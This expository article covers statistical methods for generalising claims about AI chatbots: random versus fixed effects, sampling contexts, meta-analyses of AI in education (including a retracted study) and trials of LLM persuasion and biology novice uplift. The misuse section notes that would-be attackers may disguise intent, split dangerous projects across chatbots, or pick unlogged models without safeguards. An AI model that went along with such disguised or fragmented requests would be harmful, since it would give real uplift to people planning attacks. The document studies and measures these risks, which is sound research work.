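The trial with patent lawyers had 133 participants but only one drafting tool. Its margin of error shows how much the result might change with different lawyers, but not with a different tool. A claim about "chatbots" generalizes over systems, tasks and settings as well as people, so researchers who want to make one have to sample all four.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

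In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the **language-as-fixed-effect fallacy**, the mistake of testing people on a few words and drawing a conclusion about the whole language. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell Clark's thought experiment. One experimenter believes people do better at a task such as spelling with nouns than with verbs. Another believes the opposite, and both are wrong. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. By chance, the first experimenter's nouns are easier than her verbs, and the second's are harder. Both get statistically significant results, and testing more people on the same words would only make each more confident.

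Statisticians call a factor **fixed** if the conclusion covers only the values tested, and **random** if those values stand in for others that researchers could have used. Both experimenters treated people as random and words as fixed, but drew conclusions about all words.

The mistake was still common decades later, according to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012). In studies of implicit attitudes, for example, participants saw pictures of particular African American and white people, who stood in for everyone in those groups. Judd, Westfall and Kenny show that ignoring the variation between pictures can bias the analysis substantially, and they recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and between stimuli together.

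Researchers don't need a perfectly random sample of stimuli to use a model with random effects. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that a random effect only reflects that they could have chosen other stimuli. But no model will correct for an unusual selection of stimuli.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of AI. They gave GPT-4 lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. In 500 trials it was right 48.2% of the time, with a conventional margin of error of about four percentage points. Putting the list before the question raised the score to 76.2%. Keeping the original wording but replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The margin of error was correct for one question about one pair of words, but far too small for a claim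 about GPT-4's ability to count. The same mistake is possible with newer models.

### More people or more contexts

A trial of a chatbot in one school, like a spelling test with only a few words, samples only a small part of what it is meant to represent. Suppose researchers draw *k* deployment contexts at random from those a claim covers, recruit *n* people in each, and give the AI to half of them. The true effect varies between contexts with standard deviation τ, and people's scores within each arm vary with standard deviation σ.

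The estimate from any one context can miss the overall average for two reasons. The context may be unusual, which adds a variance of τ², or the people in it may be, which adds 4σ²/n, as in the earlier formula for a single trial. Averaging over *k* independent contexts divides both by *k*:

variance of the average effect = τ²/k + 4σ²/(kn)

The first term depends only on the number of contexts, so recruiting more people in the same contexts doesn't reduce it. The second depends only on the total number of people, *kn*. The table shows what happens with 1,000 people, a τ of 0.3 and a σ of 1.

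| Contexts | People in each | Variance from contexts | Variance from people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0900 | 0.0040 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.0450 | 0.0040 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0180 | 0.0040 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0040 | 0.07 |

Researchers who studied only one context would probably report a standard error of 0.06, the square root of 0.004, and a margin of error of about 0.12 SD. That margin is right for a claim about their own context, but for a claim about all contexts it should be about 0.6 SD. Even with a million people in that one context, the standard error for the broader claim would still be 0.30.

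The researchers also couldn't discover their mistake from their own data, because estimating τ takes at least two contexts. With several contexts, they can calculate the standard error of the average by dividing the standard deviation of the estimated effects by √k. A few contexts still give a poor estimate of how much effects vary, so with three, a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the average instead of the usual two.

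Each context should include people with and without the AI. If the chatbot classes are all in one school and the control classes in another, any difference between the schools will look like an effect of the chatbot. *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers, 1999) discusses a similar approach in psychology, where researchers match or counterbalance words to handle differences between them. When every context includes both groups, its general difficulty cancels out and only differences in the effect remain, which is why τ refers to the effect and not to the scores.

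Adding a school usually costs more than adding a student. If setting up a new context costs as much as *c* extra participants, the most efficient number of participants per context is (2σ/τ)√c. With the values in the table and *c* = 25, this is about 33. Researchers who expect effects to vary less across contexts should put more participants in each one.

### Twenty settings with the same model

The formula assumes the contexts are independent draws, but twenty schools that all use the same chatbot aren't independent. If that chatbot is unusually helpful, it will be unusually helpful in all twenty.

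Suppose that, of the 0.09 variance between contexts, 0.04 comes from differences between systems and 0.05 from differences between settings. With one system in twenty settings, the variance is 0.04 + 0.05/20 + 0.004, which gives a standard error of 0.22. If the researchers instead divide the twenty settings equally among five systems, without adding participants, the first term falls to 0.04/5 and the standard error to 0.12.

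Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies similar reasoning to research that uses LLMs to mark language learners' writing. Kishore simulated three models each marking 120 pieces of writing, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs per wording. When one model marked the same work repeatedly with the same instructions, its marks agreed closely (.91 to .94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a single mark scored only .74 on a similar scale for how well it would generalize to other models and wordings.

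Running the same model five times raised this to .78. Four marks from two models, with two wordings each, raised it to .88 at a lower cost. The data are invented, so the exact figures don't matter, but the example shows why repeating a test can make a result look more reliable than it is.

Kishore also lets researchers treat the models as fixed if they only want to know how those three models would respond. The score for the whole panel, with one run of each wording, then rises from .93 to .98, but the higher score applies only to this narrower claim. Treating the models as random is difficult because three models give very little information about how much models differ. The 95% interval for the variance between models runs from 0.020 to 4.136, a roughly 200-fold range.

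For many claims about chatbots, the best solution is to test every system the claim covers. A few products may account for most students' use, and a trial that includes all of them has no sampling error from the choice of system. Such a trial supports a claim about those products in the versions tested. Researchers still have to sample tasks and settings, because there are far too many to test them all.

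### Making a list to draw from

Before drawing a sample, researchers have to define the target population. "University students using general-purpose chatbots for coursework in 2026" is a reasonable start, but it leaves open whether to sample students or conversations. Sampling students gives each student equal weight, while sampling conversations gives the most weight to the heaviest users.

Counting messages instead of conversations can also change the mix of uses in a sample. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and finds an average of 3.13 turns in tutoring or teaching conversations and 1.35 in translation conversations. With equal numbers of each, tutoring would make up half of the conversations but about 70% of the turns. For a claim about how AI affects people, a person or a person's use over a week is usually a better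 unit than a message.

The next step is to list the contexts. AI companies' usage studies are the most obvious source, since they cover very large numbers of conversations. Contractor and Reyes report, using OpenAI's figures, that college-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning. Learning-related messages from these users therefore make up roughly an eighth of all ChatGPT messages. OpenAI also sorts conversations into 24 topics, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applies the same categories to users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, so researchers can check whether the mix of topics is similar across countries.

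Anthropic publishes similar studies of its model Claude. In its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) classifies conversations by the skills of the user and the AI, task complexity, Claude's autonomy, whether Claude succeeds, and whether the purpose is personal, educational or work. Most of these could define groups to sample from, but success is a poor choice because it is partly a result of using the AI.

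Anthropic's March report (2026) drew on a million conversations from one week in February, according to the trade publication PPC Land. It found that the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of traffic on the Claude.ai website, down from 24% in November. A trial of only those ten tasks would therefore miss about four fifths of ordinary use. Drawing tasks at random, in proportion to their share of use, would give uncommon tasks a chance of being selected too.

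Researchers usually can't assign the people in these records to a trial, so they take tasks from the records, recruit people who do such tasks, and randomly decide who gets the AI. They have to use some judgement to turn "help with statistics homework" into a particular assignment.

Another approach is to let people use a chatbot as they normally would and then compare their use with the records. Participants in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used a study chatbot for about two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries. Their queries included every text-based category in a list of real ChatGPT tasks, which is good evidence of coverage. But the participants were students, and many of the topics reflected their courses and worries, so the proportion of conversations in each category may differ from that of ordinary users.

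### What usage records miss

A company's records cover only its own products. Claude may attract more programmers than another chatbot, and even Anthropic's own products differ. Anthropic's March report describes coding moving from Claude.ai to the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Its June report (Anthropic, 2026) gives monthly results for the API as well as for chat and Cowork conversations. A researcher who used only the chat figures would see coding decline as programmers moved to the API, even if they used Claude as much as before.

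Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The missing records may not matter much for a claim about students, but they matter a great deal for one about misuse, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs and to choose a model without safeguards.

Records can also mislead readers about why people want help. A would-be attacker can pose as a student, or split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions spread across several chatbots. Classifying conversations is difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, an automatic classifier agreed well with human labels on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A classifier for how people used the chatbot, such as to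 express feelings, scored only 0.55, and it was right 35% of the time when it labelled a conversation as expressive.

Surveys can fill some of the gaps, especially by asking people which other AI products they use. Anthropic launched one in April 2026 because its records didn't show what happened outside users' sessions. To study misuse, researchers may also need police records, interviews with security experts and descriptions of past attacks. These sources give a list of plausible contexts but rarely a reliable estimate of how common each one is.

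### Oversampling rare and dangerous uses

Suppose 1% of conversations with a chatbot involve a dangerous request. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten, too few to measure how the chatbot responds. Researchers can **oversample** them by drawing 500 dangerous conversations and 500 ordinary ones, then **reweight** the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real share.

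If the chatbot gives a harmful answer in 20% of the dangerous conversations and 0.2% of the ordinary ones, the overall rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.4%

A researcher who forgot to reweight would report 10.1%, about 25 times the correct rate. Oversampling reduces the standard error for dangerous conversations from about 13 percentage points to about two. The standard error for the overall rate is about 0.2 points with either sample, so in this example oversampling barely affects the precision of the overall estimate.

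The weights are accurate only if the records are. If the records miss concealed intent and 2% of conversations are actually dangerous, the overall rate is about 0.6%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. As with the invented school districts, publishing the rate for each group lets readers recalculate the overall rate using better estimates of the shares.

Misclassifying a few dangerous conversations as ordinary can have a large effect on the overall rate, because each ordinary conversation in this sample stands for 99 times as many real conversations as each dangerous one does. Researchers can reduce this risk by having people read some of the conversations that the classifier labelled ordinary.

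### Ordinary use and adversarial tests

In an adversarial test, testers search for inputs that make a system fail. If they try 200 attacks and 40 work, the 20% success rate depends on how skilled the testers were and which attacks they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use. But even one success shows that the failure is possible, which may be all a developer needs to know to start fixing it.

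A sample of ordinary use can estimate how often a failure occurs, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If researchers see no failures in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 30,000 failures a day.

A claim about misuse may need both kinds of evidence. Determined attackers search for weaknesses just as testers do, so an adversarial test can resemble what they do more closely than a sample of ordinary conversations. The test shows what attackers could get the system to do, but researchers still need evidence about how many people would try and whether the answers would help them.

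### Two trials that varied the conditions

Two large trials show what researchers gain by varying conditions deliberately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested whether LLMs can change people's political opinions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) looked at loneliness and dependence on AI.

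| | Persuasion trial | Psychosocial trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76,977 adults in the UK | 981 participants |
| Systems | 19 LLMs | One chatbot |
| Subject of conversation | 707 political issues | Open-ended, personal or non-personal |
| Other variation | Eight persuasion strategies | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice |
| Length | About nine minutes on average | Four weeks |

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They instructed an LLM to persuade each participant of a position on one issue, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Across the conditions tested, the AI moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

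The first part of the study used ten issues. The researchers then collected topics from the polling company YouGov, added positions generated by GPT-4o for 15 policy areas, and removed unsuitable ones by hand, which left 697. They excluded topics that were highly specific to the UK or referred to individual people, so this isn't a random sample of political disagreements, and the results don't cover attempts to change opinions of a particular candidate. But 697 issues support a claim about policy issues in general much better than ten would. If the effect varied between issues with a standard deviation of five points (an invented figure), the choice of issues would add an error of about 1.6 points with ten issues and about 0.2 points with 697.

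Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the persuasion strategy, partly because LLMs can be sensitive to small changes in their instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, so a trial that tested only such appeals would have underestimated how persuasive the models could be.

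A claim about these conversations can reasonably leave out personalization, because giving the model information about the participant moved opinions only about 0.4 points further. But it needs to specify the model version. GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. In a direct comparison the gap was 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points they predicted from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

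"Larger models are more persuasive" is also less general than it appears. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9) among models that companies had trained in their own ways. A regulator who predicted a commercial model's persuasiveness from its size could easily be wrong.

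The 19 LLMs came from only four families (GPT, Grok, Llama and Qwen), which limits their variety, and they didn't include Claude or Gemini. All the participants were in one country and one setting, a paid online survey. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up such demanding political conversations outside a survey. In terms of the variance formula, the trial has hundreds of issues but only one setting, which its huge number of participants can't make up for.

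The trial supports the claim that LLMs from these families, when told to persuade, could shift British survey participants' stated opinions on many policy issues. It doesn't show how many votes such models would change in an election. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters, but it too tests written conversations.

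Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combinations of model, training, strategy and personalization. They used part of the data to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, then measured an actual effect of 15.9 points in those conversations, compared with the average of 9.4. The average depends on the mix of conditions the researchers chose, so the 15.9-point estimate is more relevant to assessing what a skilled propagandist could do.

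Fang and colleagues assigned people to combinations of three chatbot modes and three types of conversation to test whether mode or conversation type affected loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

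An equal split would put about 327 participants in each mode. Without adjusting for starting scores, a comparison between two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. Every condition involved the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one, and "chatbots don't cause loneliness" would be a serious misreading.

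The conditions in this trial are best treated as fixed, because Fang and colleagues chose text and two kinds of voice to compare those particular modes rather than drawing them from a long list. The result supports the claim that, over four weeks with this chatbot, the choice of mode or conversation type among those tested probably made no large difference on average. A companion app that plays a romantic partner could have quite different effects.

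The study could have tested more chatbots without recruiting more people. With five chatbots in each of the nine conditions, each combination of chatbot and condition would have had about 22 of the 981 participants. That is too few to compare individual combinations, but each mode would still have had about 327 people, and the comparison between text and voice would no longer have depended on a single product.

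## Combining studies of different interventions

Few research teams have the resources to test many chatbots in many settings, so broad claims about AI and learning usually rest on **meta-analysis**, which statistically combines results from separate studies. The studies use different tests, so reviewers first convert each result to units of standard deviation. The usual measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between the groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Reviewers then take a weighted average of these effects.

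### Fixed-effect and random-effects averages

If study *i* has an estimated effect yᵢ and a weight wᵢ, then

pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook of the health research organisation Cochrane, describe two ways to choose the weights. A **fixed-effect meta-analysis** normally assumes that every study estimates the same effect and that the results differ only by chance. Each study's weight is then one divided by its squared standard error:

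wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

A **random-effects meta-analysis** assumes that the studies estimate different but related effects. The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the weights become

wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²)

The **between-study variance**, τ², corresponds to the between-context variance in the earlier formula for sampling contexts. Reviewers estimate τ² from how much more the results vary than chance would explain.

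Suppose a chatbot trial with 1,600 students finds a gain of 0.05 SD, and four trials with 100 students each find gains of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 SD. A common method of estimating τ² gives about 0.10.

| Invented example | Fixed effect | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight that goes to the large trial | 80% | 26% |
| Average effect | 0.14 SD | 0.39 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.70 |

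A random-effects model gives the large trial less weight because that trial estimates the effect precisely in only one setting. That makes sense if the chatbot really helped the students in the small trials more. But if other small trials found no effect and were never published, the random-effects average is the more misleading of the two. *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) points out that reviewers usually plot both kinds of result in the same way, so readers can easily miss the difference.

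### The mean and the next setting

The confidence interval in the table is for μ, the mean of the true effects:

confidence interval = μ̂ ± 1.96 × SE(μ̂)

The hats mark estimates. A school that wants to know what will happen in its own classes needs a **prediction interval**, the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting should fall:

prediction interval = μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

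The value of *t* comes from a *t*-distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are studies, so it is 2.78 for five studies and close to 2 for many. In the invented example, the prediction interval runs from −0.59 to 1.36, so the chatbot could do serious harm in the next school even though the average effect is probably positive. More studies would shrink SE(μ̂) towards zero, but the prediction interval would never become much narrower than two τ on either side of the mean.

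*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. Across 22 studies, the programmes improved quality-of-life questionnaire scores by an average of 7.4 points, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 10.3. The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 20 points to a decline of 5. Siemens and colleagues recommend also reporting what share of comparable studies would show a meaningful benefit or harm. Counting any change of at least five points as meaningful, they expect a benefit in about 65% and harm in about 3%.

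These percentages depend on the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution, and on an estimate of τ² that can be poor when there are few studies.

### Large effects, and a retraction

Two meta-analyses from 2025 supplied much of the early evidence that ChatGPT helps students learn. Deng and colleagues pooled 62 studies and found an effect size of 0.70. Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and found an effect size of 0.867, which would move an average student above about 81% of the control group. Lawson and colleagues note that effects this large would make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which are designed specifically to teach.

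Six days after Wang and Fan's paper came out on 6 May 2025, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) reanalysed its data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Once they adjusted for **publication bias**, the tendency of studies with positive results to get published more often, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. Their adjusted estimate for learning was 0.37, but it was too uncertain to establish a benefit.

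The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026. By then it had more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The retraction notice mentions "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without describing them, and Wang and Fan didn't respond to the journal. The retraction removes a reason to believe that ChatGPT has a large benefit, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT has no benefit.

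Deng and colleagues' paper drew similar criticism, partly because many of its studies compared groups that differed in more than their access to ChatGPT. It also isn't independent support for Wang and Fan's result. Both teams searched for studies from late 2022 onwards, and 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) quotes the researcher Ilkka Tuomi as saying that Wang and Fan copied Deng and colleagues' search terms, including the spelling mistakes.

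### What a prediction interval from −1.521 to 1.908 implies

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (Bartoš et al., 2026) pooled 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education. After adjustment for publication bias, the estimated mean effect was 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted figure. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 0.000 to 0.323, and the prediction interval ran from −1.521 to 1.908.

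If the true effects are roughly normal, this interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so

standard deviation ≈ (1.908 + 1.521) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.875

Zero is 0.196 / 0.875, or about 0.22 standard deviations, below the mean. About 41% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the effect would be negative in about 41% of comparable settings. By the same method, the effect would be worse than −0.2 SD in about a third of settings and better than +0.2 SD in about half. Just over a sixth of settings would fall between −0.2 and +0.2 SD, even though that range contains the mean.

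"AI improves learning by 0.2 SD" is therefore a poor prediction for almost any particular school. But the 41% is a share of settings like those studied, so it doesn't mean that AI harms 41% of students. It also doesn't describe schools in general, because researchers chose which products and classes to study.

### Why finer categories may not help

One response is to replace "AI" with something narrower, such as "AI tutoring in secondary schools". Reviewers test such categories by looking for **moderators**, study characteristics that go with larger or smaller effects. Bartoš and colleagues found no moderator that identified a consistent benefit. They also found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023, even though ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022.

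To be useful, a category would have to explain much of the variation in effects. Suppose someone found a feature that split the settings into equal halves with mean effects of +0.5 and −0.1. That would be an impressive discovery, but the effects within each half would still have a standard deviation of about 0.82, and about 27% of settings in the better half would have a negative effect. Reducing that share to 5% without raising the mean would require a standard deviation of about 0.30.

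Studies may not report the feature that explains why their effects differ. For example, the Turkish maths trial distinguished a chatbot that gives hints from one that gives answers, but a reviewer can't do the same for studies that don't describe their chatbots. Categories that are easy to code, such as the students' age or the subject, may matter less. Even when studies in one category find larger effects, the comparison is observational because nobody assigned studies to categories at random.

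A narrower claim needs its own evidence. If effects vary as much within the narrower category as outside it, "AI tutoring improves learning in secondary schools" is no better as a prediction than "AI improves learning", even though it sounds more careful.

### When bad studies look like real variation

Reviewers estimate τ² from the variation in results that chance doesn't explain, and some of that variation can come from how the studies were done rather than from differences between the chatbots. *Prediction intervals reporting in orthodontic meta-analyses* lists bias as a source of this variation, alongside differences between participants and interventions. The test is another source, since some studies let students use the AI while taking it.

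Converting results to standard deviations can also make equal gains look different. A gain of five points is 0.50 SD in a class whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but 0.25 SD in a more mixed class with a standard deviation of 20. Simple mistakes can distort results much more. If a reviewer enters the standard error of the mean for groups of 25 students as the standard deviation, an effect of 0.2 becomes 1.0.

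Publication bias can make a constant effect appear to vary. Suppose a chatbot raises scores by exactly 0.10 SD everywhere, and journals publish only significant gains. A trial with 100 students then needs an estimate of about 0.39 to get published, and the published trials of that size would average 0.48. Published trials with 1,600 students would average 0.14. A reviewer who compared the small and large trials might conclude that the chatbot works better in small classes.

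Statisticians correct for publication bias by modelling how likely journals are to publish each kind of result, or by checking whether less precise studies report larger effects. Neither approach is fully reliable. According to *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* (2023), most correction methods don't perform well across all conditions, including different amounts of variation between studies. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, point out that standardized effects and their standard errors are mathematically related, so they can be correlated even without publication bias.

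A small meta-analysis has little power to detect publication bias. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* found no sign of it in studies of programming courses, but had only eleven estimates to test. Leaving out one study at a time gave averages between 0.06 and 0.21.

Bartoš and colleagues' mean of 0.196 is therefore probably closer to the truth than the unadjusted figure, but it is less certain than its interval suggests. Their prediction interval is probably too wide to describe what AI does in classrooms, since an effect of 1.9 SD would lift an average student above 97% of the control group. Even if three quarters of the variance came from bad studies and the mean stayed at 0.196, about 33% of settings would still have a negative effect, compared with 41% with the full variance.

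### Apples and oranges

Critics have long complained that meta-analysis combines studies that aren't comparable. The average effect of a maths tutor, a grammar checker and a chatbot that writes essays isn't the effect of any of them. Patrick O'Neill made a version of this objection in a 2026 audit of 14 meta-analyses of AI in education. Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* reports that O'Neill found no coherent construct in any of the 14 and severe variation between studies in all of them. Tuomi goes further and calls Deng and colleagues' pooled result meaningless because the studies are so different.

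The usual reply is that mixing apples and oranges is fine if the question is about fruit. Someone who knows the average weight of the fruit in a mixed crate can estimate the weight of a lorryload without knowing which pieces are apples. But that average won't help someone choose a machine to peel oranges.

Some questions about AI do require an average across different interventions. A ministry that has to permit or ban all AI tools in schools, for example, needs an average over everything that students would use. A meta-analysis can estimate this only if its studies cover the same mix of uses, and that mix may be very different from what students do at home. The studies also all have to measure the outcome the ministry cares about.

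Another reason to combine varied studies, according to Deeks and colleagues, is to investigate whether an effect is consistent across populations and interventions. Bartoš and colleagues' results are useful for this. Their mean doesn't help a school much, but the spread around it is good evidence against a general claim in either direction. "Meaningless" is too harsh for an analysis that reports this spread, though it is a fair description of how people used the 0.70 and 0.867. Researchers can also use partial pooling, which combines one average for everything with a separate average for each product.

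### Updating the average as studies accumulate

The journal took almost a year to retract Wang and Fan's paper. Researchers keep updating a **living meta-analysis**, so they can add new studies and correct mistakes much sooner. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a living meta-analysis of generative AI and mathematics learning that has been running since January 2026. The researchers search for new studies every two months and publish a numbered version with a list of changes. The table compares the current version of *LLAMA LIMA* with its second and fifth versions.

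| Version | Studies | Average effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| 5 | 34 | 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.79 |
| 6 (November 2026) | 37 | 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.72 |

For version 6, Strohmaier and colleagues added five studies and removed two, one because they had wrongly coded its control group and the other because it used another team's data without acknowledgement. When a study's results look implausible, they contact its authors and exclude the study if nobody replies.

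The interval for the mean has narrowed by about a third since version 2, but effects still vary a lot. The standard deviation is 0.42 between studies and 0.39 between different results from the same study. These imply a prediction interval of roughly −0.6 to 1.7 for one outcome in a new study, with about 19% of true effects below zero, compared with Bartoš and colleagues' 41%. The difference could be due to the focus on mathematics, the stricter screening or the higher mean, which Strohmaier and colleagues didn't adjust for publication bias because they found weak evidence against such bias.

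Unlike Bartoš and colleagues, they found strong evidence for some moderators. The average effect was 0.68 in studies where both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, but 0.09 where AI replaced the teacher. These averages come from different comparisons, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that AI works better alongside a teacher. In the second kind of study, only the control group had a teacher, so an effect near zero would mean that students learned about as much from AI as from a teacher, which some schools would consider a success. Only four studies tested replacing the teacher, and the interval for their average effect runs from −0.35 to 0.52.

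Effects were also larger with longer use, from 0.39 for one hour in total to about 0.81 for eight. Strohmaier and colleagues tested each moderator separately, so they can't tell whether the extra hours helped or longer studies differed in other ways, such as having a teacher present. The evidence on working alone versus in groups was moderate or strong, depending on the statistical assumptions.

More frequent updates can't supply information that the original studies didn't collect. None of the 37 studies measured how much students already knew about using AI, and only three measured their general academic ability. Seventeen didn't assign students or classes at random. If new studies have the same gaps, future versions could give a very precise average and still leave a teacher unable to predict which students will benefit.

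## Studies of whether AI helps people cause harm

Strohmaier and colleagues pooled 37 studies of AI and mathematics learning. Public studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons are much rarer, and two of the most important, both from February 2026, seem to conflict. In one, people with LLMs were no more likely to finish a series of laboratory tasks than people without them. In the other, LLMs more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology questions and computer tasks. Neither study supports a claim as broad as the headline it could easily be given, "LLMs do not help" for the first and "LLMs enable attacks" for the second.

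### Two biology studies

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that this did not show whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran a trial to find out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices were given goals but no instructions and worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The main outcome was whether people finished three core tasks, which use harmless materials to model part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

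*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Most of the team came from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

| | Active Site trial | Scale AI and SecureBio study |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | LLMs from three companies, without safety classifiers, plus the internet | Several LLMs, with safeguards, plus the internet |
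| Comparison | The internet, with AI tools blocked | The internet, with AI tools forbidden |
| People | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments |
| Task | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Outcome | Finishing all three core tasks | Accuracy |
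| Result | 5.2% with LLMs, 6.6% without | Over 17% with LLMs, about 5% without |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

A safety classifier is a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers.

The two ratios are of different kinds. The 0.79 is a risk ratio, one group's success rate divided by the other's. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but they label the interval around that figure as one for an odds ratio. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats their phrase. The odds of a right answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and they rise faster than the chance itself. When the chance of a right answer goes from 5% to 17%, it increases about 3.4 times.

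### Why both results can be right

Even 3.4 is above the upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial, so the two studies would conflict if they estimated the same thing. Their interventions and comparisons are quite similar, since both used leading models from around mid-2025 and tried to keep the control group from using AI, including AI summaries in search results. The participants differed somewhat more, but the studies differed most in their tasks and outcomes.

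Unlike answering a question, finishing a laboratory sequence requires getting through every step, so help with most steps may not be enough. In the Active Site trial, the share of people who completed a given step was larger in the LLM group than in the internet group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But very few people in either group finished all three core tasks.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the two results as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That may be true, but the laboratory trial also included steps that people did on a computer, and the models often got one of those steps wrong.

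*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined participants' chats and notebooks for one of the core tasks, in which they had to choose suitable materials and a method before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate for the physical part could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%).

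The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, so correct advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. But bad advice probably explains part of the low success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

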